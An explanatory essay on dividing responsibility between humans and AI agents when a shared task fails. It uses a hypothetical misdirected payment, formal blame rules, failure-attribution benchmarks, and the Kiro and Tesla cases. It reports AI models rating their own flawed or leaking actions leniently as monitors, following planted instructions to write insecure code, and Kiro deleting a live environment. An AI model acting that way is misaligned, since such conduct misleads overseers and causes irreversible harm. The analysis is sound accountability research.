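All these fixes rely on the harness because it can check whether a message came from the keyboard, while the model can only judge from the text. An agent's statement that someone approved a step is therefore not evidence that they did. If the payment agent reports that the human confirmed the new account, it may have misread the transcript or written the confirmation itself. An auditor should look for the harness's record of the approval, and the harness should refuse to submit a payment without that record.

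### Judging its own work

Developers also use models to check what agents have done. Asking the same model a follow-up question in the same session takes the least computation, since the computer can reuse the processing it has already done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this changes the model's ratings. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions for correctness or risk, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10, and presented the actions in three ways. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a fresh conversation. In the second, it appeared in an earlier assistant message. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

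They used four coding and tool-use datasets:

- fixes for real software bugs, which the models rated for correctness
- fixes with a security flaw, which the models had written after following a bad instruction planted in the code
- 200 computer-use scenarios, including phishing e-mails and fake virus warnings
- a simulated office in which an agent could leak confidential documents by e-mail

Software tests show whether each fix in the first dataset works, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separate good fixes from bad ones. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing fix has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC is 1 for perfect ratings and 0.5 for random ones.

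In a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model's fix was in an earlier assistant message and to 0.89 when the model rated the fix in the same reply that contained it. Given a passing and a failing fix, the model ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly at baseline and 8 to 11 in 100 when the work was presented as its own. The drop came mainly from failing fixes, which received higher ratings than in a fresh conversation. These figures come from a single monitoring model, which is named as Claude Sonnet 4 in the paper's text and as GPT-5 in a caption.

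Some of the shifts on the other datasets were large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a flawed fix when the fix appeared as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

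Telling a model who had written a fix made little difference to its ratings. In fresh conversations, its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Moving the model's own fix into an assistant message changed the ratings much more.

Position explained only part of the effect. When a different model had written the fix, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the fix appeared in an assistant message. Khullar and colleagues conclude that a model somehow recognises its own work, which is striking because models can do poorly when asked directly whether work is theirs. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work will therefore overestimate how well it judges its own.

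The tasks were short, so the size of the bias in long sessions is unknown. The bias also didn't appear in every task. When the models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the essay was presented as their own.

If the bias carries over to mixed trajectories, it would favour the agent. A payment agent asked to explain the lost $10,000 would judge its own unchecked entry at step 2 alongside the human's click at step 4. It might excuse its entry and put most of the blame on the human.

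The remedy is to copy the steps into a fresh conversation and ask for the assessment there. All the steps are then in one user message, so the role tags no longer separate the human's from the agent's. The harness therefore has to label each step "human" or "agent", using its own log and not the agent's summary. Khullar's results suggest that these labels would do little to bias the auditor, since naming the author in words barely changed the ratings.

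## How much of a bad outcome is due to the human, and how much to the agent?

Even a complete log of the lost payment would not settle how to divide the $10,000 loss between the agent and the human. Philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several rules for this, and the rules give different answers. For simplicity, we assume that a careful check by either party would have exposed the fraud, and we leave out the fraudster, who is the main culprit.

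### Causes and degrees of responsibility

The simplest test, familiar from law, is *but-for causation*. An action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The agent's unchecked entry and the human's click are both but-for causes, and each remains one even though the other party was also careless.

This test finds too many causes. It counts the human's request to pay the supplier, because without that request there would have been no payment to misdirect. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that also considers what is normal, since normality is known to affect what people call a cause. Asking for an invoice to be paid is normal, so the request is a weaker candidate for the cause than paying a new account without checking it, which shouldn't be normal.

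The test can also find too few causes. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter made the difference, so nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by defining a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own action became decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make it 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

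In the lost payment, k is 0 for the agent because a check at step 2 would have prevented the loss by itself. It is 0 for the human too, so both have a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares, so they don't have to add up to 1. If five managers had also approved the payment without looking, and any of them could have stopped it, all seven parties would have a degree of 1. The degree is lower when one careless act would have been enough to cause the loss. Suppose the software releases a payment if *either* the agent or the human approves it, and both do. Neither could have stopped the payment alone, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

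All this assumes the facts are known, but the human didn't know that the details were false. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a party thought possible before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. He alone is responsible for the death, but if nobody knows who has the bullet, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

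Suppose the human thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the details on the form were false. Her degree of blame for confirming is then 0.001. The agent had read an e-mail announcing new bank details, a well-known warning sign, so suppose it should have estimated the chance at 1 in 20. The human would have caught the error in 30% of the cases where the details were false, so the agent's degree of blame is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. This calculation uses the estimate the agent should have made, which may differ from the one it did make. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for some patients. Judged by his own beliefs, he has no blame, but a lawyer would argue that he ought to have known. An accounts clerk with training in payment fraud could face the same argument.

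The definitions deliberately leave out intentions, so a high degree of blame is not a moral verdict.

### Dividing the $10,000

To split the bill, the company needs shares that add up to $10,000. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, provides them. Start with both parties careless and make them careful one at a time, noting how much of the loss each change removes. If the agent becomes careful first, its change removes the whole $10,000 and the human's removes nothing. If the human goes first, it is the other way round. Each party's share is the average over the two orders:

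½ × $10,000 + ½ × $0 = $5,000

The rule compares what the human did with what a careful person would have done. It doesn't use her past record, so the split would be the same whether she usually caught nine in ten false accounts or none.

Her record does matter if the company instead follows the expected loss through the session. With an agent that checks, the expected loss is $0. After the unchecked entry it is 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000, since the human misses seven errors in ten. After her click it is $10,000. The agent's step added $7,000 and the human's added $3,000, which is her advantage of −0.3 converted into dollars. (The same subtraction can serve as a training signal, as a later section explains.)

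This method assigns a better reviewer more of the loss for the same miss. Someone who catches 90% of false details would bear $9,000 of this loss, while someone who never catches any would bear nothing. This looks less unfair over many sessions, because the reviewer also earns credit for her catches. In ten sessions with false details, this human misses seven at $3,000 each and catches three, each of which lowers the expected loss by $7,000. Both totals are $21,000, so her balance is zero. The agent's balance is ten times $7,000, or $70,000, which is the company's entire loss. Because the method compares the human only with her own average, it can't show whether that average is too low.

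| Account | Agent | Human | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causation | A cause | A cause | Could this party have prevented the loss? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | How close was this party's action to being decisive? |
| Shapley value | $5,000 | $5,000 | What is an even-handed split, ignoring who acted first? |
| Change in expected loss | $7,000 | $3,000 | How much worse did each step make the prospects? |

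A company deciding where to add a check needs only the but-for answer. The expected-loss figure is more useful to a developer, who wants to know how much damage unchecked entries cause when this particular human is the last safeguard.

### Why no blame rule has every desirable property

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, looked for a good rule for teams that make a series of decisions. They divide up the team's average shortfall from the best possible performance, rather than the loss in one session. Four of the properties they wanted are:

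- *efficiency*, meaning that the shares add up to the whole shortfall
- *symmetry*, meaning that parties who contribute equally to it get equal blame
- *invariance*, meaning that a party gets no blame if changing its conduct would never help, whatever the others did
- *performance monotonicity*, meaning that a party never gets more blame for switching to conduct that leaves the team at least as well off, given what the others are doing

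They proved that no rule has all four. A variation on the payment session shows why. Suppose 1 invoice in 100 has false bank details, so an unchecked payment loses $100 on average. The agent could check for free but never does. The human can check reliably, but checking takes $100 worth of her time.

If she doesn't check, the company loses $100 per payment. Checking would prevent that loss but would itself cost $100, and if the agent did its job, she would have nothing to improve. She therefore gets no blame under invariance, and the agent gets the blame for the whole $100 under efficiency.

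If she does check, the company spends $100 per payment. Neither party can improve this alone, because she still spends the time if the agent starts checking, and the fraud losses return if she stops. The company would save the $100 only if both changed, so symmetry and efficiency assign each of them $50 of the blame. This violates performance monotonicity, because her blame rises from $0 to $50 for a choice that left the company no worse off.

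The two costs don't have to be exactly equal for the conflict to arise. If the check takes only $90 of her time, checking saves the company $10 per payment, yet her Shapley share rises from $5 to $45. A company that cut bonuses according to Shapley shares would reward its staff for not checking the agent's work.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several other rules. Under *marginal contribution*, each party's blame is the amount it could have saved by changing alone. This rule has performance monotonicity, but in the lost payment it assigns $10,000 to each party, which adds up to twice the actual loss. Their own rule, *average participation*, takes each possible group of parties, divides what that group could have saved equally among the members who contribute to the saving, and averages the results. With the $90 check, the human's blame falls from $20 to $15 when she checks, so she has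 an incentive to check. But the rule assigns $60 of the remaining $90 shortfall to nobody.

One of their simulations resembles a mixed trajectory, although both parties were software. One agent steered across a grid with dangerous squares, and a second agent, the overseer, could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overseer used a model of the first agent's mistakes to decide when to override. A rule with good incentives should assign the overseer the least blame when that model is accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value did not. In another simulation, with four agents, marginal contribution assigned no blame to anyone because at least two agents had to change their behavior before the outcome improved.

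### When changing one step changes the next

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines single sessions in which each party sees only part of the situation. An analysis of such a session can easily go wrong if it changes one action and leaves the rest of the record as it was.

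In one of their examples, an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have tried again an hour later if he hadn't done it then. Two of his actions would have to change for the victim to survive, so a version of Chockler and Halpern's rule gives him a degree of responsibility of 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. Likewise, suppose the payment agent would have entered the false details at step 3 if it had not done so at step 2. Its degree would fall from 1 to 1/2 because it was more persistently careless. The 2022 paper prevents this by no longer counting a party's own further mistakes in its favour.

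In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and the assassin, who is watching, poisons the wine instead. Under an influential definition by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this result with a definition based on the smallest set of changes that would have altered the outcome. An action counts as a cause only if the party would have had the same information when choosing it.

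Researchers tested the older definitions of responsibility on a card game in which two simulated partners play against two opponents. Correcting the definitions' errors changed the partners' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on the method, though typical changes were smaller. One simple five-round draw had 19 different explanations, each a minimal set of changes that would have won the game.

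### When nobody is responsible, and when several are

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call a party responsible if it could have guaranteed a better outcome, whatever anyone acting later did. Under this strict definition, an outcome can have no responsible party or several. In a case they borrow, two factories can pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, each is responsible, since either could have saved the fish by not polluting. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion of responsibility* and warn that it leads to a circle of blame. The lost payment has the same structure if the agent and the human each choose only whether to check.

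The opposite problem is a *responsibility gap*. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed clemency alone. Suppose the company's bank will try to recall the $10,000 only if the agent files a fraud report and the human signs it, and the agent never files one. The agent couldn't have guaranteed a recall because the human might not have signed, and the human couldn't have guaranteed one because there was no report to sign. The company could close this gap by letting either party request a recall, but if neither did, both would be responsible, and responsibility would be diffused again. Giving the job to one of them avoids both problems, but then only one of them is checking.

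Changing the order in which people act can sometimes close a gap, but it can't remove diffusion that exists when they act simultaneously. Jiang and Naumov also proved that no efficient general procedure can detect either problem when a compact formula describes the rules. This hardly matters for a two-party payment, because anyone can check the four combinations by hand.

A bigger limitation is that the definition assumes each party knows what the others have already done. If the confirmation screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, the human could still have guaranteed the money's safety by refusing to confirm, so she would count as responsible for a fraud she had no way of noticing.

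Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, take into account what each party ought to have known. In their framework, an AI decides alone when it is confident and refers the case to a human when it is not. They compare each error with what a human working alone would have done:

| | The AI referred the case | The AI decided alone |
|---|---|---|
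| A human alone would also have got it wrong | The human is responsible | The AI and whoever designed the referral system |
| A human alone would have got it right | Does not arise | The AI and whoever designed the referral system |

The bottom left cell is empty because the framework treats a referred case as if the human had handled it alone. This doesn't fit the payment session well, because the agent had already filled in the wrong account before the human took over. It is also unclear whether step 3 counts as a referral, since the agent asked her to log in and confirm but never mentioned that the account was new. She bears the whole responsibility if any request for help counts as a referral, but the agent and its designers bear it if only a request to check the account counts. The content of the request has to matter, because otherwise an agent that referred everything would never be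 responsible for anything.

The researchers tried the framework on a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used a stronger image-recognition model in place of the human, which let them look up how it would have classified every image. Of the system's 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were unavoidable but not referred, and only 2 were unavoidable and referred. The framework therefore attributed two errors to the simulated human.

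### Finding the decisive step automatically

Developers face a similar problem whenever a team of AI agents fails at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests how well language models can solve it. The model reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the step with the *decisive error*. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest one counts.

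Steps 2 and 4 of the lost payment both fit this definition, and the agent gets all the responsibility because it acted first. This convention will usually favour the human when the agent hands the last step of a task to them. But if she had pasted the fraudster's account number into her original request and the agent had paid it without question, she would bear all the responsibility.

The Who&When dataset has 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. Three experts needed 84 hours to label them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step where the error occurred was right 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would score about 21% and 12%. In the longest logs, with around 100 steps, accuracy at finding the step was close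 to zero.

Newer work suggests that requiring a single answer was part of the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought contributed to a failure. Across 289 logs, the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a good approach would have been. When the researchers sampled several answers from each model and compared them with all the experts' views, the models did much better than their scores on Who&When suggested. This format suits sessions with both human and agent actions, since it could list both the unchecked entry and the careless click, along with how many reviewers blamed each.

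Some failures are less ambiguous. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement among annotators on 400 failed runs of τ²-Bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests. Kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On 86 longer software tasks, kappa was 0.67.

Another approach is to create failures with known causes. The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 of them, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), the best systems now get almost all of the benchmark's single-agent cases right. High scores can be misleading, though, because *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, inserting the error left no reasoning after the faulty step. Choosing the last step that contained any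 reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

These benchmarks use runs by AI agents, not sessions in which a real person took over. τ²-Bench comes closest to including a human, with a language model playing the customer. Scores for identifying the agent at fault would also mean less in a session with one human and one agent, because a random guess would be right half the time.

The usual definition of a decisive error can treat a human as one more member of the team, but testing a correction is then difficult. Zhang and colleagues assume that everyone acts correctly after the corrected step, while *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the rest of the run unfold. Suppose the correction is that the agent adds "these bank details are new" to its request at step 3. If we assume the human acts correctly from then on, the payment is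 safe and the missing warning was a decisive error. If we let the session unfold, the answer depends on what she would have done with the warning. A developer can't find that out by rerunning the session from step 3, because only the agent can be rerun.

### What would the human have done otherwise?

The company can best predict her behaviour from her record, but that record may cover only a few sessions. If the 30% comes from 3 catches in 10 sessions, a standard 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 7% to 65%, so the agent's share of the expected loss could be from $3,500 to $9,300. With 30 catches in 100 sessions, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%, and the agent's share to between $6,000 and $7,900.

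In the 2021 simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, relying on a single best estimate typically put too much blame on an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They suggest giving each party only the smallest amount of blame consistent with the evidence. They name this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this rule, with 100 sessions of data, the agent would bear $6,000 and the human $2,100, and the company would have to absorb the unassigned $1,900.

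More data can't solve every part of the problem. Suppose the company has learned from thousands of sessions that the clerk catches 30% of false details without a warning and 60% with one. In this session there was no warning and she missed the error. If a warning only adds to the errors she would have caught anyway, it would have worked in 30 of every 70 misses, or 43%. But a warning might also make her miss some errors she would otherwise have caught, and then it could have worked in as many as 60 of every 70 misses, or 86%. Both possibilities fit the data exactly, so the data can't show which is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2022 paper, and get around it in their experiments by assuming one particular family of models. They also take the players' policies as given, which is reasonable for simulated card players but not for an accounts clerk.

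Her record also depends on the agent. If it has been right for months, she may have stopped looking closely, and her 30% catch rate then partly reflects the agent's reliability and how many payments the company asks her to approve in a day. Her own average is therefore hard to justify as the standard. If the company instead compares her with a trained reviewer who catches 90% of false details, the expected loss after the agent's entry is only $1,000, and her share rises from $3,000 to $9,000. Data can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on how much care the company was entitled to expect from her.

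The company could at least measure her catch rate directly by planting harmless invoices with false details, much as firms send their staff fake phishing e-mails. Estimating a rate near 30% to within five percentage points would take about 320 planted invoices. By then she would probably have noticed and started checking more carefully than usual.

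## Whom do people, companies and courts hold responsible?

A company that has just lost $10,000 will probably start by looking at the human, whose name is on the payment, and is unlikely to calculate a Shapley value to divide responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses well-known accidents to argue that blame often falls on the nearest human when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a human operator in a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

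In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging, and the designers had not included the water-level display that the operators needed.

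Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. One pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. It crashed into the Atlantic about four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but the plane had added to it. The controls gave no sign that the two pilots were steering in opposite directions. At extreme angles the stall warning went silent, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

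Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if something goes wrong in the handover, only the pilot can have failed. The payment agent can be defended in a similar way, because its job at step 3 was to ask for confirmation and it did.

Her most recent case is from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver may have been looking down, but Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

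Elish selected the few accidents herself, so they can't show how often this happens, and she is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The overdoses took nearly two years to become public, and by then inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong. The human in the payment session is in a weaker position on both points, because the supplier will soon complain that nobody has paid, and the false account number was on the form in front of her.

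### What experiments show about blame

Experimental results are more mixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. The 50 people in the first study blamed the AI more than the user, with average ratings of 78 and 45.

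The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user also told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the ratings were almost the same as in the basic story.

In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Combining it with the second study shows how people judged a human and an AI for the same conduct:

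| What the party did | Average blame if it was the AI | Average blame if it was the human |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked them as instructed | 47 | 87 |
| Told the other only to make money | 26 | 50 |
| Decided to hack them, and did it | 74 | 94 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more in every row. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, even when the story describes them making the same decision.

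Blame also depended on who else was in the story. In the fourth study, the AI's developer had either skipped security tests or ignored the results. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but barely changed those of the AI. The fifth study split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In the basic story, this reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. An incident report that mentions only "the user" and "the agent" may therefore lead readers to judge the user more harshly than one that also mentions the agent's maker.

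All of these stories involve a deliberate crime, and no human takes over the last step from the AI in any of them. An earlier experiment is closer to the payment session. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, the machine got less blame. Both parties made a mistake in the lost payment, so people who heard about it might blame the agent less. However, Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system.

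### Using an AI to keep one's distance

Elish's operators got more blame than they deserved, but people can also use an AI to avoid blame they do deserve. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to an AI and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get false reports by asking for profit, without telling it to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

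Carro and Lagnado's ratings suggest that this kind of vagueness also reduces the blame observers assign. A user who told the AI to hack bank accounts got 87 for blame, and one who asked only for money got 50. The lower rating is fair if the second user had no idea what the AI would do, but someone hoping it would cheat could have typed the same request. Similarly, a manager might tell the payment agent to clear every invoice by Friday without mentioning checks. If a payment goes wrong, he can say he never told anyone to skip the checks.

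The two effects can occur in the same session. The manager's vague instructions at the start protect him from blame, while the clerk is open to blame because she clicked at the end.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon and the Financial Times have given conflicting accounts of a December 2025 outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The newspaper's article, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that lets customers explore their spending on Amazon's cloud.

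Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. One senior employee said this was one of at least two recent outages in which engineers had let an AI resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

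Amazon published a reply the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the disruption as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said that no customer had contacted it about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called AI's involvement a coincidence.

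The two sides also disagree about the other outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the other outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the other incident took place elsewhere in Amazon.

Much of the disagreement about the December outage comes from answering different questions. The newspaper's sources were explaining who *chose* the deletion, and their answer was Kiro. Amazon was explaining who *authorised* it, or at least whose mistake gave Kiro the power to do it, and its answer was the people who set up and used the permissions. Both answers can be true, and Amazon's published reply, which doesn't mention Kiro, doesn't dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment. There is also little disagreement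 that Kiro *executed* the deletion, using the engineer's permissions.

They do disagree about whose conduct made the difference. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have wanted to. The newspaper's sources don't establish that a human would have found a safer fix. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which would be a good argument if Amazon had given figures to support it.

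Amazon's explanation of "user error" resembles a moral crumple zone but doesn't quite fit, because the person who misconfigured the permissions may not have been the engineer using Kiro. Amazon also changed its own procedures to require a second engineer to review access to live systems. The check makes sense on either account of the outage.

A similar argument began in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference to AI was gone by the time engineers met to discuss the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It also said that its systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg,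 2026) connects the site's problems to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. If so, the agent made much the same mistake as the payment agent, which acted on an e-mail it should have checked.

Amazon responded to outages by having senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Every such change then has a named human who authorised it. But that engineer, like the clerk at step 4, will be blamed for anything she misses, however little time she had to look.

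### Recording who was driving

Carmakers and regulators have dealt with shared control for longer than the makers of AI agents have. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver having to watch the road. It requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on and off, when it signaled the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating. A harness could keep similar records of control authority and hand-offs for an agent.

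A driver assistance system can switch itself off just before a crash, so knowing who was in control at the moment of impact isn't enough to assign responsibility. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, dealt with this in a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A 2025 amendment reduced the number of crashes that companies have to report but kept the 30-second window. The order only determines which crashes companies must report, and doesn't make them liable for those crashes.

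A time limit would work less well for the payment agent. The human might log in two hours after the agent asked her to, and a 30-second window would miss the agent's part. A better rule would count any payment in which the agent had filled in part of the form, however long ago.

### The Tesla verdict

A crash in Florida in April 2019 shows the value of looking at the last few seconds. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

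The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, so a record of the moment of impact alone would have shown McGee driving by himself. Before that, Autopilot was steering while McGee pressed the accelerator. Autopilot would otherwise have kept to 45 miles per hour on that road. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the automatic braking. A log with a single entry for who was in control couldn't have shown how McGee and Autopilot shared it.

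The car's data helped both sides. It showed that McGee had overridden the speed limit, but also that the car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian without sounding an alarm or braking. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for not paying attention. Each lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so he would pull over, put the car in park and start again, which took two and a half minutes on average.

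Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, and the plaintiffs' experts accepted that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial anyway. She wrote that an injury can have several legal causes and that none of them has to be the main one. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent and that Tesla had let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. She did not require proof that McGee would have left his phone on the floor if he had been driving an ordinary car.

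In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the victims' side. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation for its share, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jury put most of the blame on the nearest human, as Elish would expect, but it also blamed the manufacturer. An earlier jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

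An appeals court may still overturn the verdict or reduce the damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla has appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company can't deserve a $200 million punishment for an accident that was mostly the driver's fault. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

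The case is only a rough guide to the payment session. It concerned a death and an injury, whereas US courts often leave purely financial losses to the contract between the parties. But Judge Bloom's reasoning about complacency would apply if an agent had been right for months and then asked a clerk to confirm one more payment.

### Two legal doctrines for hand-offs

Lawyers have long dealt with harm that one person starts and another completes. The details vary between countries, but two doctrines from English law fit hand-offs particularly well.

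*Innocent agency* applies when someone commits a crime through a person who doesn't know about it. If a poisoner gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine and the patient she gives it to dies, the law treats the poisoner as the killer. The nurse is the "innocent agent"; in this doctrine, an agent is a human being, not software.

In the payment session, the fraudster is in the poisoner's position, because he got the human to send him the money without her knowing that she was doing so. The AI agent can't be in that position, even though it chose the account and asked her to confirm without mentioning that the details were new. Under the doctrine, the principal must be able to commit a crime, and the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who can. The doctrine also doesn't move the guilt to the company that made the agent, because that company didn't intend to steal anything. If a user tells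 an AI to hack bank accounts, as in Carro and Lagnado's second study, the doctrine isn't needed, because the AI is simply the user's tool.

The doctrine does help in judging hand-offs. It doesn't treat the nurse as having decided to poison anyone, because the poisoner kept the crucial fact from her. Likewise, if nobody told the human that the account was new, her click is weak evidence that she decided to pay a new account. The agent didn't mean to deceive her, but she lacked the same kind of information.

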